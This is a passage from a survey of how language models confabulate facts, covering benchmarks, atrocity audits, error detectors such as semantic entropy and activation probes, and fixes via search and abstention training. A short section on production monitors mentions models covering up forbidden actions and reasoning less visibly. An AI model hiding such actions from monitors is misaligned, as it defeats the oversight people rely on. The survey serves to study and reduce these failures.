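where *K* is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. An answer with 36 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones has *P* = 0.9. If *K* is 64, *R* is 0.56 and *F* is 0.69. VeriScore, also from 2024, leaves out sentences that nobody could verify, such as opinions and advice. Chakrabarti's study of how errors follow one another likewise relied on splitting answers into claims.

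Checking each claim in an answer separately can miss that the answer doesn't address the question. Suppose a model is asked about the genocide against the Tutsi, replies "Burundi, 1972" and adds nine accurate details about the killings of that year. A checker would find nine true claims and one false one and score the answer 90%, although all of it describes the wrong event.

A list of required facts avoids this problem. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people write down which facts a good answer must contain. An answer passes only if a grading model finds that it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's name. If "Rwanda" and "1994" were essential facts, the answer about Burundi would fail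 even if its details were accurate.

Graders often make mistakes on this task. When Cheng and colleagues compared their grader with human annotators, it found 78% of the answers in which the annotators saw a contradiction. The annotators agreed with only 63% of the answers it flagged. A long answer can therefore fail for an error it doesn't contain. The best models passed both checks on only 47% of the image questions, and some of those failures must be due to grader mistakes.

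Some newer tests give no credit to a document with even one serious error. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, three judges grade each document against a list of criteria, but a document with one material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets them all. This suits legal work, where one invented precedent can ruin a filing, but the score is a poor estimate of how many claims are false.

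### Results for current models

The best models now answer far more AA-Omniscience questions correctly than the best models of a year ago did. In the table, the figures for wrong answers, GPT-5's net score and the hallucination rates of the two Claude models were calculated from published figures.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
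| GPT-5, high effort | original, 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | original, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | v1.1, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score when the test appeared in November 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 44, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 67. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because models score about two points lower on average on version 1.1 than on the original. Fable 5.2 makes less than half as many errors as Opus 4.1 did, but its hallucination rate is higher. It answers many more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it still guesses more than half the time.

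GPT-6.2 Astra behaves similarly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Only Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra. Since Astra's accuracy is below 79%, a 59% hallucination rate means it must give wrong answers to more than 12% of all questions.

Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. This means each got at most 4% of the questions wrong, about a third of Fable's share. Fable still has the higher net score because it gets many more questions right, so users who can check its answers might prefer it. Users who most want to avoid false statements might prefer Gemini.

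The effort setting matters as well as the model. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts Carbon's hallucination rate at 11%, up from Argon's 4%. Huxiu does not give the effort setting, but it was probably high, because the launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are for high effort. If so, the same model guesses more readily when it reasons for longer.

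Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, all run without search. On 100 difficult human-written questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which implies that it got 27% wrong. Its net score was therefore 33, and its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' formula was 68%. Anthropic also tested for false premises and for factual errors in other languages, and reported each separately.

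### With and without search

All of those results come from models without search, but many chat products can look facts up. In late 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models with and without search. The results for five of them show the range.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
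| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The table shows that models far apart in what they can recall may be close together once they can search. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of search. Accuracy also counts abstentions as failures, so a low closed-book score doesn't necessarily mean many false statements. An earlier Claude Opus model, for example, declined almost two thirds of the questions in SimpleQA Verified.

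Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools answered SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly, while the best score without tools was 55.6%. These questions have short answers that a web page states outright, so a model that can search does not need to answer from memory. The questions in Google's search test are evidently harder, since even Gemini 3 Pro failed about one in six.

### Tests of historical knowledge

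General tests of factual accuracy are a poor guide to how accurate a model is on history. One such test, AA-Omniscience, groups history with the other humanities and the social sciences, and a model's rank in one field doesn't reliably predict its rank in another. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first in the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

Hist-LLM (2024) tests only historical knowledge. It uses the Seshat Global History Databank, in which scholars have recorded the features of hundreds of past societies. Each question gives a society and a feature, such as scale armour, and the model must classify the feature as present, absent, inferred to be present or inferred to be absent. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the four answers, so a model that always chose "present" would score 25%.

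Of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46%, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored lowest, at 33.6%. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo placed scale armour in Egypt some 1,500 years too early. The models did better on the earliest periods than on recent centuries, possibly because so many features were absent from early societies. Scores varied less by region than by period. The stronger models did best on the Americas and worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

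The questions concern institutions and technologies, not the dates of events, so the poor results for sub-Saharan Africa don't show that models are more likely to confuse Rwanda and Burundi than, say, France and Belgium. The scores also understate the models' factual knowledge because of the format. A model that answers "present" when the scholars had only inferred as much gets no credit, although it has said nothing false about the past. The models are also more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would do.

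### Audits on mass atrocities

The most detailed audit of chatbots' answers about atrocities, *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), tested the September 2023 versions of Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, and Microsoft has renamed Bing Chat as Copilot.

They wrote 74 questions about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War, covering Jewish, Polish and Ukrainian victims. The questions asked how many victims there were, who the perpetrators were and whether particular groups were guilty. Each chatbot received every question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, always in a new conversation, which produced 666 answers. Two people compared the answers with a baseline drawn from the work of Western and Ukrainian experts, and they agreed closely on the quarter of the answers that both coded.

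The best combinations of chatbot and language matched the baseline only about half the time. Bard did best in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian its answers were almost twice as likely to be inaccurate. Bing Chat did well in English but poorly in Ukrainian, where it often gave irrelevant answers to questions with less common terms such as "Banderites", a name for followers of the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian matched the baseline about 30% of the time or less. ChatGPT varied less between languages and more often gave partly right answers. For example, when asked how many Jews were killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, it answered 30,000 to 60,000, while the established figure is about 33,000.

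The subject made as much difference as the language. Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of the general questions about the Holocaust correctly in English. All three chatbots usually gave accurate answers about Babyn Yar, but they did worse on the 1941 pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in the small town of Liubar. They were least accurate overall on atrocities against Ukrainians. None of ChatGPT's answers to these questions in Ukrainian fully matched the baseline, although it did substantially better in other languages.

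More than half of Bard's answers contained additional false claims, such as wrong dates and quotations from witnesses who never existed. In Ukrainian, it stated that Bandera was arrested in July 1941 for refusing to fight the Soviet Union. As with "Burundi, 1972", most of the details in this false statement were real. The Germans did arrest Bandera that month, but because he would not withdraw a declaration of Ukrainian independence.

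Language mattered far more here than in Manev's experiments, where answers about capitals hardly differed between languages. This is probably mainly because many of the questions concerned contested events on which texts in Russian and Ukrainian disagree. The baseline also included expert interpretations, such as who bore responsibility, so a mismatch is not always a factual error in the way a wrong year is. Makhortykh and colleagues asked each question only once per chatbot and language, and some of the groups were small, so repeating the test could have changed the more extreme percentages, such as ChatGPT's zero.

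UNESCO's 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust collects examples instead of measuring error rates. In one, ChatGPT invented a Nazi campaign to murder Jews by drowning them in rivers and lakes. In another, Bard made up quotations from witnesses to massacres. Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024, so these examples too concern early products. They show that such inventions happened, but not how common they were then or are now.

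A 2025 audit by Roberto Ulloa, Makhortykh and others put common denialist claims about four atrocities, including the genocide against the Tutsi, to models from five families. The questions about Rwanda were in English and French. The models were generally accurate about the Holocaust and less consistent about less documented events, such as the Cambodian genocide. The audit tests whether a model resists a false claim in the question, which is a different ability from recalling where and when an atrocity took place.

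### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these tests ask a model each question only once, so they can't distinguish a model that is always wrong about an event from one that is sometimes wrong. In 2026, for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and what they call civic responsibility.

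Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The most common faults were presenting old figures or policies as current and applying a rule from one part of the UK to all four nations, rather than inventing facts. In a few cases, a chatbot clearly contradicted its earlier answers, and one stopped answering coherently.

The questions concern British public life, including voter ID and support for asylum seekers, so the results don't carry over directly to history, where facts such as the year of a genocide don't go out of date. But asking the same question every day would be just as useful for history. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer each day, a single test will miss the fault 95% of the time. Over 70 days, the chance of never seeing it is 0.95⁷⁰, or less than 3%.

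Repeating a question daily isn't enough to determine why an answer changed. The model may have sampled a different token, the company may have updated the model, or a web search may have returned different pages. Also asking the question many times on the same day would help, because differences within an hour are unlikely to come from an update.

Publishing an accurate article is not enough to correct a chatbot's answers to news questions, at least not straight away. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models repeated false claims circulating online even after its journalists had published corrections.

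### Country and year as separate errors

None of these tests gives separate error rates for the country and the year of an event. SimpleQA and Google's test of recall both limit each question to one fact. This simplifies grading but makes it impossible to see whether two errors occur together, which is the most informative thing to know about the running example.

Suppose a model answers the question about the genocide against the Tutsi 100 times, with these invented results:

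| | 1994 | 1972 or another wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 90 | 4 |
| Burundi | 1 | 5 |

An ordinary grader would mark 10% of the answers wrong. In the table, the country is wrong in 6% of the answers and the year in 9%. If the two errors were independent, they would occur together in about 0.5% of the answers (0.06 × 0.09). They occur together in 5%, about nine times as often. If most of those five answers give 1972, the model is substituting one event for another, whereas the four answers with Rwanda and a wrong year look more like an imprecise memory of the date.

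Researchers running a good test of this kind would also ask for the country and the year in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the other. They would repeat the questions in French, Kinyarwanda and Kirundi, and count hedged answers separately from confident ones.

Testing a strong model on a famous event would require many repetitions. If a model gave the wrong country once in 1,000 answers, a test with 100 attempts would miss the error about nine times out of ten. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 answers with no errors.

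## Detecting a confabulation in a single answer

Unlike a researcher scoring a benchmark, a user who reads "Burundi, 1972" usually doesn't know the right answer. A detector can compare the model's answer with further answers from the same model, examine its activations, or look up the claim. The first two methods work only if the model's errors differ measurably from its correct answers.

### Semantic entropy

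A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) based a score on this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use "confabulation" only for errors that are arbitrary in this way.

Counting different wordings would not work, because "Rwanda, 1994" and "It happened in Rwanda in 1994" mean the same thing. The software therefore samples several answers and has a language model group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is then

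SE = −Σ *P*(*C*) ln *P*(*C*),

where *P*(*C*) is the probability of group *C*, which comes from the probabilities of the answers in it. If the company behind a model doesn't reveal these probabilities, one can use the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose a model answers the running question ten times:

| Group | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
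|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Burundi, 1972 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Uganda, 1994 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with all different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer could choose a threshold, say 0.5, and have the software warn the user or withhold the answer when the score exceeds it.

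The score describes the question rather than any one answer, so at this threshold the software would flag both "Rwanda, 1994" and "Burundi, 1972". The score would also stay the same if six answers were Burundi and three were Rwanda.

Grouping by meaning can also go wrong when correct answers differ in detail. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model said in some answers that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, and in others that it did so on 1 October 1998. The year doesn't imply the day, so the answers fell into separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer. Five answers of "Rwanda, 1994" and five of "Rwanda, April to July 1994" would score ln 2, or 0.69, although all ten are right.

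### How well disagreement predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Four sets covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences and arithmetic, and the fifth came from Google searches. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1. They then tested how well the semantic entropy of the ten answers predicted whether the low-temperature answer was wrong.

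Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, reached 0.691. Showing the model its own alternative answers and asking whether the main one was true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

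They also adapted the method to longer texts. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Disagreement among these answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Newer comparisons are less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows the AUROC of five of the detectors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

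| Detector | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

SelfCheckGPT also samples more answers, but it measures how much they contradict the answer the user received. In the example above, seven of the ten answers contradict "Burundi, 1972" and only four contradict "Rwanda, 1994", so the wrong answer gets the worse score. This may be one reason SelfCheckGPT did better than semantic entropy. Another possible reason is that Li and colleagues sampled only five answers per question, which makes entropy a coarser measure.

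No detector did best everywhere. On science questions that require theorems, for instance, this version of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.50 and 0.56, hardly better than chance. Scores also depend on the set-up. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.69 on medical questions.

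### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the wrong answer "Burundi, 1972" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times. Farquhar and colleagues regard consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text, as a separate problem that their method doesn't address.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, often below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

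That collapse follows largely from the definition, because samples that all agree on an error must have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary. Other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to detect by sampling.

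A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. Simhi and colleagues examined errors on questions whose answers a model had known. The model was highly certain in between 9 and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

Reasoning may make errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written-out reasoning, so that the parameters stay the same. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers coincide,

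*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. In the running example, three of the four wrong answers are "Burundi, 1972" and one is "Uganda, 1994", so *C* is 6/12, or 0.5.

Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so the averages with and without it came from different problems. When Althoubi included only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors, reasoning still raised the average in all nine comparisons with enough data. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether reasoning has this effect on dates and places.

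Sampling also misses more errors later in a long answer. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. There were nearly four times as many later claims, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower. One would expect this if writing "Burundi" makes the model much more likely to write "1972" afterwards.

A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led a Llama model with 70 billion to make the same errors consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and averaged the two probes' scores:

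score = (1 − *λ*)*s*₁ + *λs*₂.

*s*₁ comes from the model that wrote the answer and *s*₂ from the second model. With the best *λ* for each case, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. When the second model was much larger than the first, the best *λ* was 0.85 or 1, so nearly all the useful information came from the larger model. The method is then close to having a more knowledgeable model check the answer.

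### Probes that flag names and dates

A probe can check for confabulation using only one answer. Researchers train it on a model's answers, labeled true or false, and the activations that accompanied them. Some probes instead learn to predict semantic entropy. These avoid the need to sample several answers for each check, but they should also miss errors that the model makes consistently, as semantic entropy does.

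Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that mark individual names, dates and citations while the model writes. For each token *i*, the probe calculates

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*),

where *h*ᵢ is the activation vector in a late layer, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits errors such as "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

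The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for evidence about every name and date in thousands of long answers. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged items. The probes therefore learned from imperfect labels and were scored against the same kind of labels.

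On long answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version of the probe that also fine-tunes small additions to the model reached 0.90. On TriviaQA, the simple probe scored 0.95 and the fine-tuned version scored 0.98.

Even the stronger probe would raise many false alarms. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of true items, it caught 72% of false ones in long answers. Suppose an essay contains 100 names and dates, and 10 of them are false. The probe would flag about 7 of the false items and 9 of the true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken.

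"Burundi, 1972" is also a difficult case for this design. Obeso and colleagues point out that many factual errors connect real things wrongly, leaving no invented name to flag. Here, only the connection to the genocide against the Tutsi is false. The labelling procedure sometimes marked whole phrases to capture such errors, but it is unclear how accurate the probes are on these errors alone.

### Transfer to new topics and models

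Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred well. The simple probe scored an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers to medical prompts that were not used in training. Probes for one model detected errors in another model's text almost as well as in their own model's, usually within 0.02 to 0.04. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

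In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on RAGTruth, in which models answer questions, summarise texts and turn structured data into prose. On a different set of questions, most of the detectors scored close to 0.5, about the level of random guessing.

The detectors' good scores on RAGTruth itself were partly misleading, because a probe could score well by recognising the type of task, without detecting any errors. One Llama model made errors in 86% of its texts based on structured data, but in only about half of its other answers. A rule that labelled every text of the first type as false, and everything else as true, had an AUROC of 0.71, while a published probe scored 0.70 on the same data.

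The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers from five models and checked those answers against facts about the world. RAGTruth counts an answer as wrong if it departs from a supplied text, and the transfer tests used older models. Tan and colleagues trained probes on either trivia or science questions and tested them on the other subject, with results between those of the two studies. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.92 when the model's wrong answers varied, but 0.69 to 0.79 when it kept giving the same wrong answer.

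Probes seem to need varied training data. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model transferred well between five kinds of true and false statement but failed to detect lies that flatter the user. Probes trained on all the kinds together worked for all of them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that one detector will work in every field. A probe for historical answers would need historical training examples, including errors that combine real countries with real years.

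### Detection without correction

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model's activations along a direction that distinguishes false answers from true ones could correct its answers. The study used seven models from three families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 TriviaQA questions at temperature zero.

Roy and colleagues trained probes on the activations just before the answer and at its first tokens. They also tried a simpler detector that used the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The table shows the best AUROC for each model's probes.

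| Model | Parameters | Right answers | Probe | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 10% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 21% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 64% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

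Token probabilities did better in the five largest models, by up to 0.10. (The paper's text gives six models and a gap of 0.157, which doesn't match its table.) Obeso and colleagues found the opposite, probably in part because they had far more training examples than the few hundred questions available here.

To steer the models, Roy and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. They added it in the layer where the probe worked best, just before the first token of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers. Steering in the final layer and sampling at a higher temperature did not help either.

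They give two possible explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or it may have some influence, but changing one layer at one position by a fixed amount may be the wrong way to use it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

It shows that a direction good enough for detecting errors may not be good for correcting them, but it doesn't show that steering can never correct an error. Simhi and colleagues' vectors corrected some errors on questions whose answers a model had known. Roy and colleagues did not separate such questions from those whose answers the model had never learned. Steering can rarely correct errors on questions of the second kind, which were probably numerous for the smallest models. Roy and colleagues also counted only right answers as successes, so a switch from a false answer to "I don't know" would not have counted.

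A result of exactly zero is surprising because the Qwen model got about 180 questions wrong, and almost any change to many of those answers should have made a few of them right by luck. The steering may therefore have changed few answers, or mostly damaged them. Six of the seven models had no post-training, and all seven are far smaller than frontier models.

Unlike token probabilities, though, probes can give a warning before the model writes anything. In three of the models, the probe worked better just before the answer than at its fourth token. Roy and colleagues state that one of these differences remains significant after Holm's correction for testing seven models. But that correction requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and theirs was 0.012. The evidence that the signal peaks before the answer is therefore weak, although Ardoin and colleagues also found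 a strong signal at that point.

### Monitors and fact-checks in use

AI companies have begun to monitor activations in their products, though mainly for other purposes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards safety work expected to produce results within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

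One reason for this work is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less. The monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A model that answers "Burundi, 1972" may not be covering anything up, so the monitors' use in production is not evidence that they would catch a wrong country or year.

Probes like those of Obeso and colleagues would need little enough extra computation for use in a product, because they use activations the model computes anyway, but they aren't accurate enough. When the researchers stopped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as soon as a probe's score passed a threshold, the answers it still gave to SimpleQA questions were more often right. But meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues call the probes insufficient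 for production use.

Checking against outside sources can catch errors that a model repeats every time, because the evidence doesn't come from the model. A search for the genocide against the Tutsi turns up Rwanda and 1994, even if the model confidently said Burundi. The check must cover the whole claim, since separate searches for its parts would confirm that Burundi exists and that mass killings took place there in 1972.

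Such checks are slow and expensive because a single sentence can contain many claims, each of which may need several searches and further calls to a language model. They are also sometimes wrong, as tests of Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure showed.

A developer could save money by looking up only the items a probe flags, which in the essay with 100 names and dates would be about 16. If the search had the error rates measured on the Wikipedia passages, it would correctly reject about 6 of the 10 false items and wrongly reject one or two true ones, whereas the probe alone would wrongly flag 9 true ones. The other false items would stay in the essay, mostly because the probe did not flag them.

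## Reducing confabulation by training, search and steering

A developer can reduce confabulation by giving the model evidence from a search, by training it to decline when it is unsure, or by changing its activations. Search can replace a wrong answer, such as "Burundi, 1972", with the right one, "Rwanda, 1994", while training to abstain mostly replaces it with "I don't know". Each method also has drawbacks, including the loss of some right answers that the model used to give.

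### How a retrieved passage replaces recall

A chat product with search turns the user's question into one or more queries, sends them to a search engine and puts passages from the results into the prompt. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it. If a UN page about the genocide against the Tutsi is in the prompt, attention can copy "Rwanda" and "1994" from there. Search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model may repeat the old mistake when search is off.

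Search can supply a fact that the model never learned or failed to recall. It can also correct a false claim from the training text, if the model gives the retrieved passage more weight than its memory. It seems to help less with false premises. *FreshQA* is a set of 500 questions about both lasting and changing facts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Search From the Start* (2026), which learned to search during pretraining, correctly answered 33.5% of the valid questions but only 4.8% of those with false premises. A larger chat model would do better on both, but the reason for the gap could apply to it too. If a user asks why the genocide against the Tutsi in Burundi began in 1972, a search using those words will return accurate pages about the killings of 1972, which seem to confirm the premise.

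Questions that need several searches carry a similar risk. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) notes that one mistaken step can send all later searches towards a coherent answer about the wrong subject. For example, a model that has wrongly identified a country as Burundi will look up Burundi's president, army and death toll, and every page it finds may be correct.

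### What search gains

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested two small open models on the same French trivia questions, with and without search. Search raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) from 47% to 79%, but raised that of Llama 3.1 (8 billion) only from 51% to 63%. The researchers suggest that Qwen gained more because it wrote better queries.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions that went beyond what they had learned. Without search, they got 19 to 39% right, largely because they often abstained. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59%. Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing, in Haiku's case partly because of the test software.

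A model can give more right answers while making almost as many false statements as before. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted right and wrong answers separately on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. The documents raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's share of right answers from 40.1% to 48.8%. Wrong answers fell only from 44.5% to 43.5%, while abstentions halved from 15.4% to 7.7%, so the extra right answers mostly replaced "I don't know". With the documents, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's share of right answers rose from 30.6% to 49.0%, and its share of wrong ones fell from 48.1% to 38.4%.

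For stronger models, how much search helps depends heavily on the question. SimpleQA Verified's developers reported that models with search tools answer its questions almost perfectly. But *WildSEEK* (2026), which tests GPT, Gemini and Claude models on simple factual queries and analytical ones, found no meaningful improvement in factuality from search. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), search made numerical estimates worse, raising the median error by 140% for a Claude Sonnet model and 77% for a Gemini Pro model. That experiment had only 25 questions per dataset, and many asked for statistics that a web page may not state in the form needed. Asking for the year of a famous genocide is much more like a SimpleQA question, so search should help with it.

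### Errors that remain with search

A model that chooses when to search may answer without searching. If the name of the genocide is familiar enough to trigger an answer, the same familiarity may make the model less likely to search, especially if it is confident of "Burundi, 1972".

The search may also return a false source. In one experiment that Huang reviews, models readily adopted a false but coherent account when it was the only outside source they had. Several matching pages are not much safer, because they may all derive from one article. In another system, labelling which passages came from the web and which from the model's memory made little difference, raising accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowering it by 0.7 on another.

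A correct passage doesn't help if the model misses or misreads it. How well a model uses a passage depends partly on where it appears in a long prompt. On FreshQA, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 9.2 points when it was given five retrieved items instead of one, but by only 2.0 points when it was given fifteen instead of ten. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that search results helped weaker models most at detecting and correcting factual errors, but weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it.

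A system can also search after the model has written a draft, and revise whatever the evidence doesn't support. Huang compares two such editors on the same drafts and evidence. EFEC raised the source-support score by 12.9 points but kept the draft's meaning in only 16% of cases. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and kept the meaning in 90%. In the running example, an editor that changes the meaning could turn "The genocide against the Tutsi took place in Burundi in 1972" into "Mass killings of Hutu took place in Burundi in 1972", which is true and well sourced but doesn't answer the question.

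### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can make a model abstain more often if an abstention earns more than a wrong answer. In TruthRL, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer "Burundi, 1972" once and "I don't know" once. If both earned −1, neither would beat the average and the model would learn nothing from them. With TruthRL's reward, the average is −0.5, so training favours the abstention.

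The table shows results on CRAG before and after this training. Abstentions are the total minus right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B, no documents | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, with documents | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, no documents | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% | 21.3% → 66.4% |
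| Qwen2.5, 7B, with documents | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |

Without documents, training prevented most of the wrong answers, but Qwen also lost almost a fifth of its right answers. Llama lost very few. With documents, Llama also gained right answers, presumably because it learned to use the passages better. When the reward treated abstentions as errors, Llama gave slightly more right answers without documents (42.8%), but all the rest were wrong.

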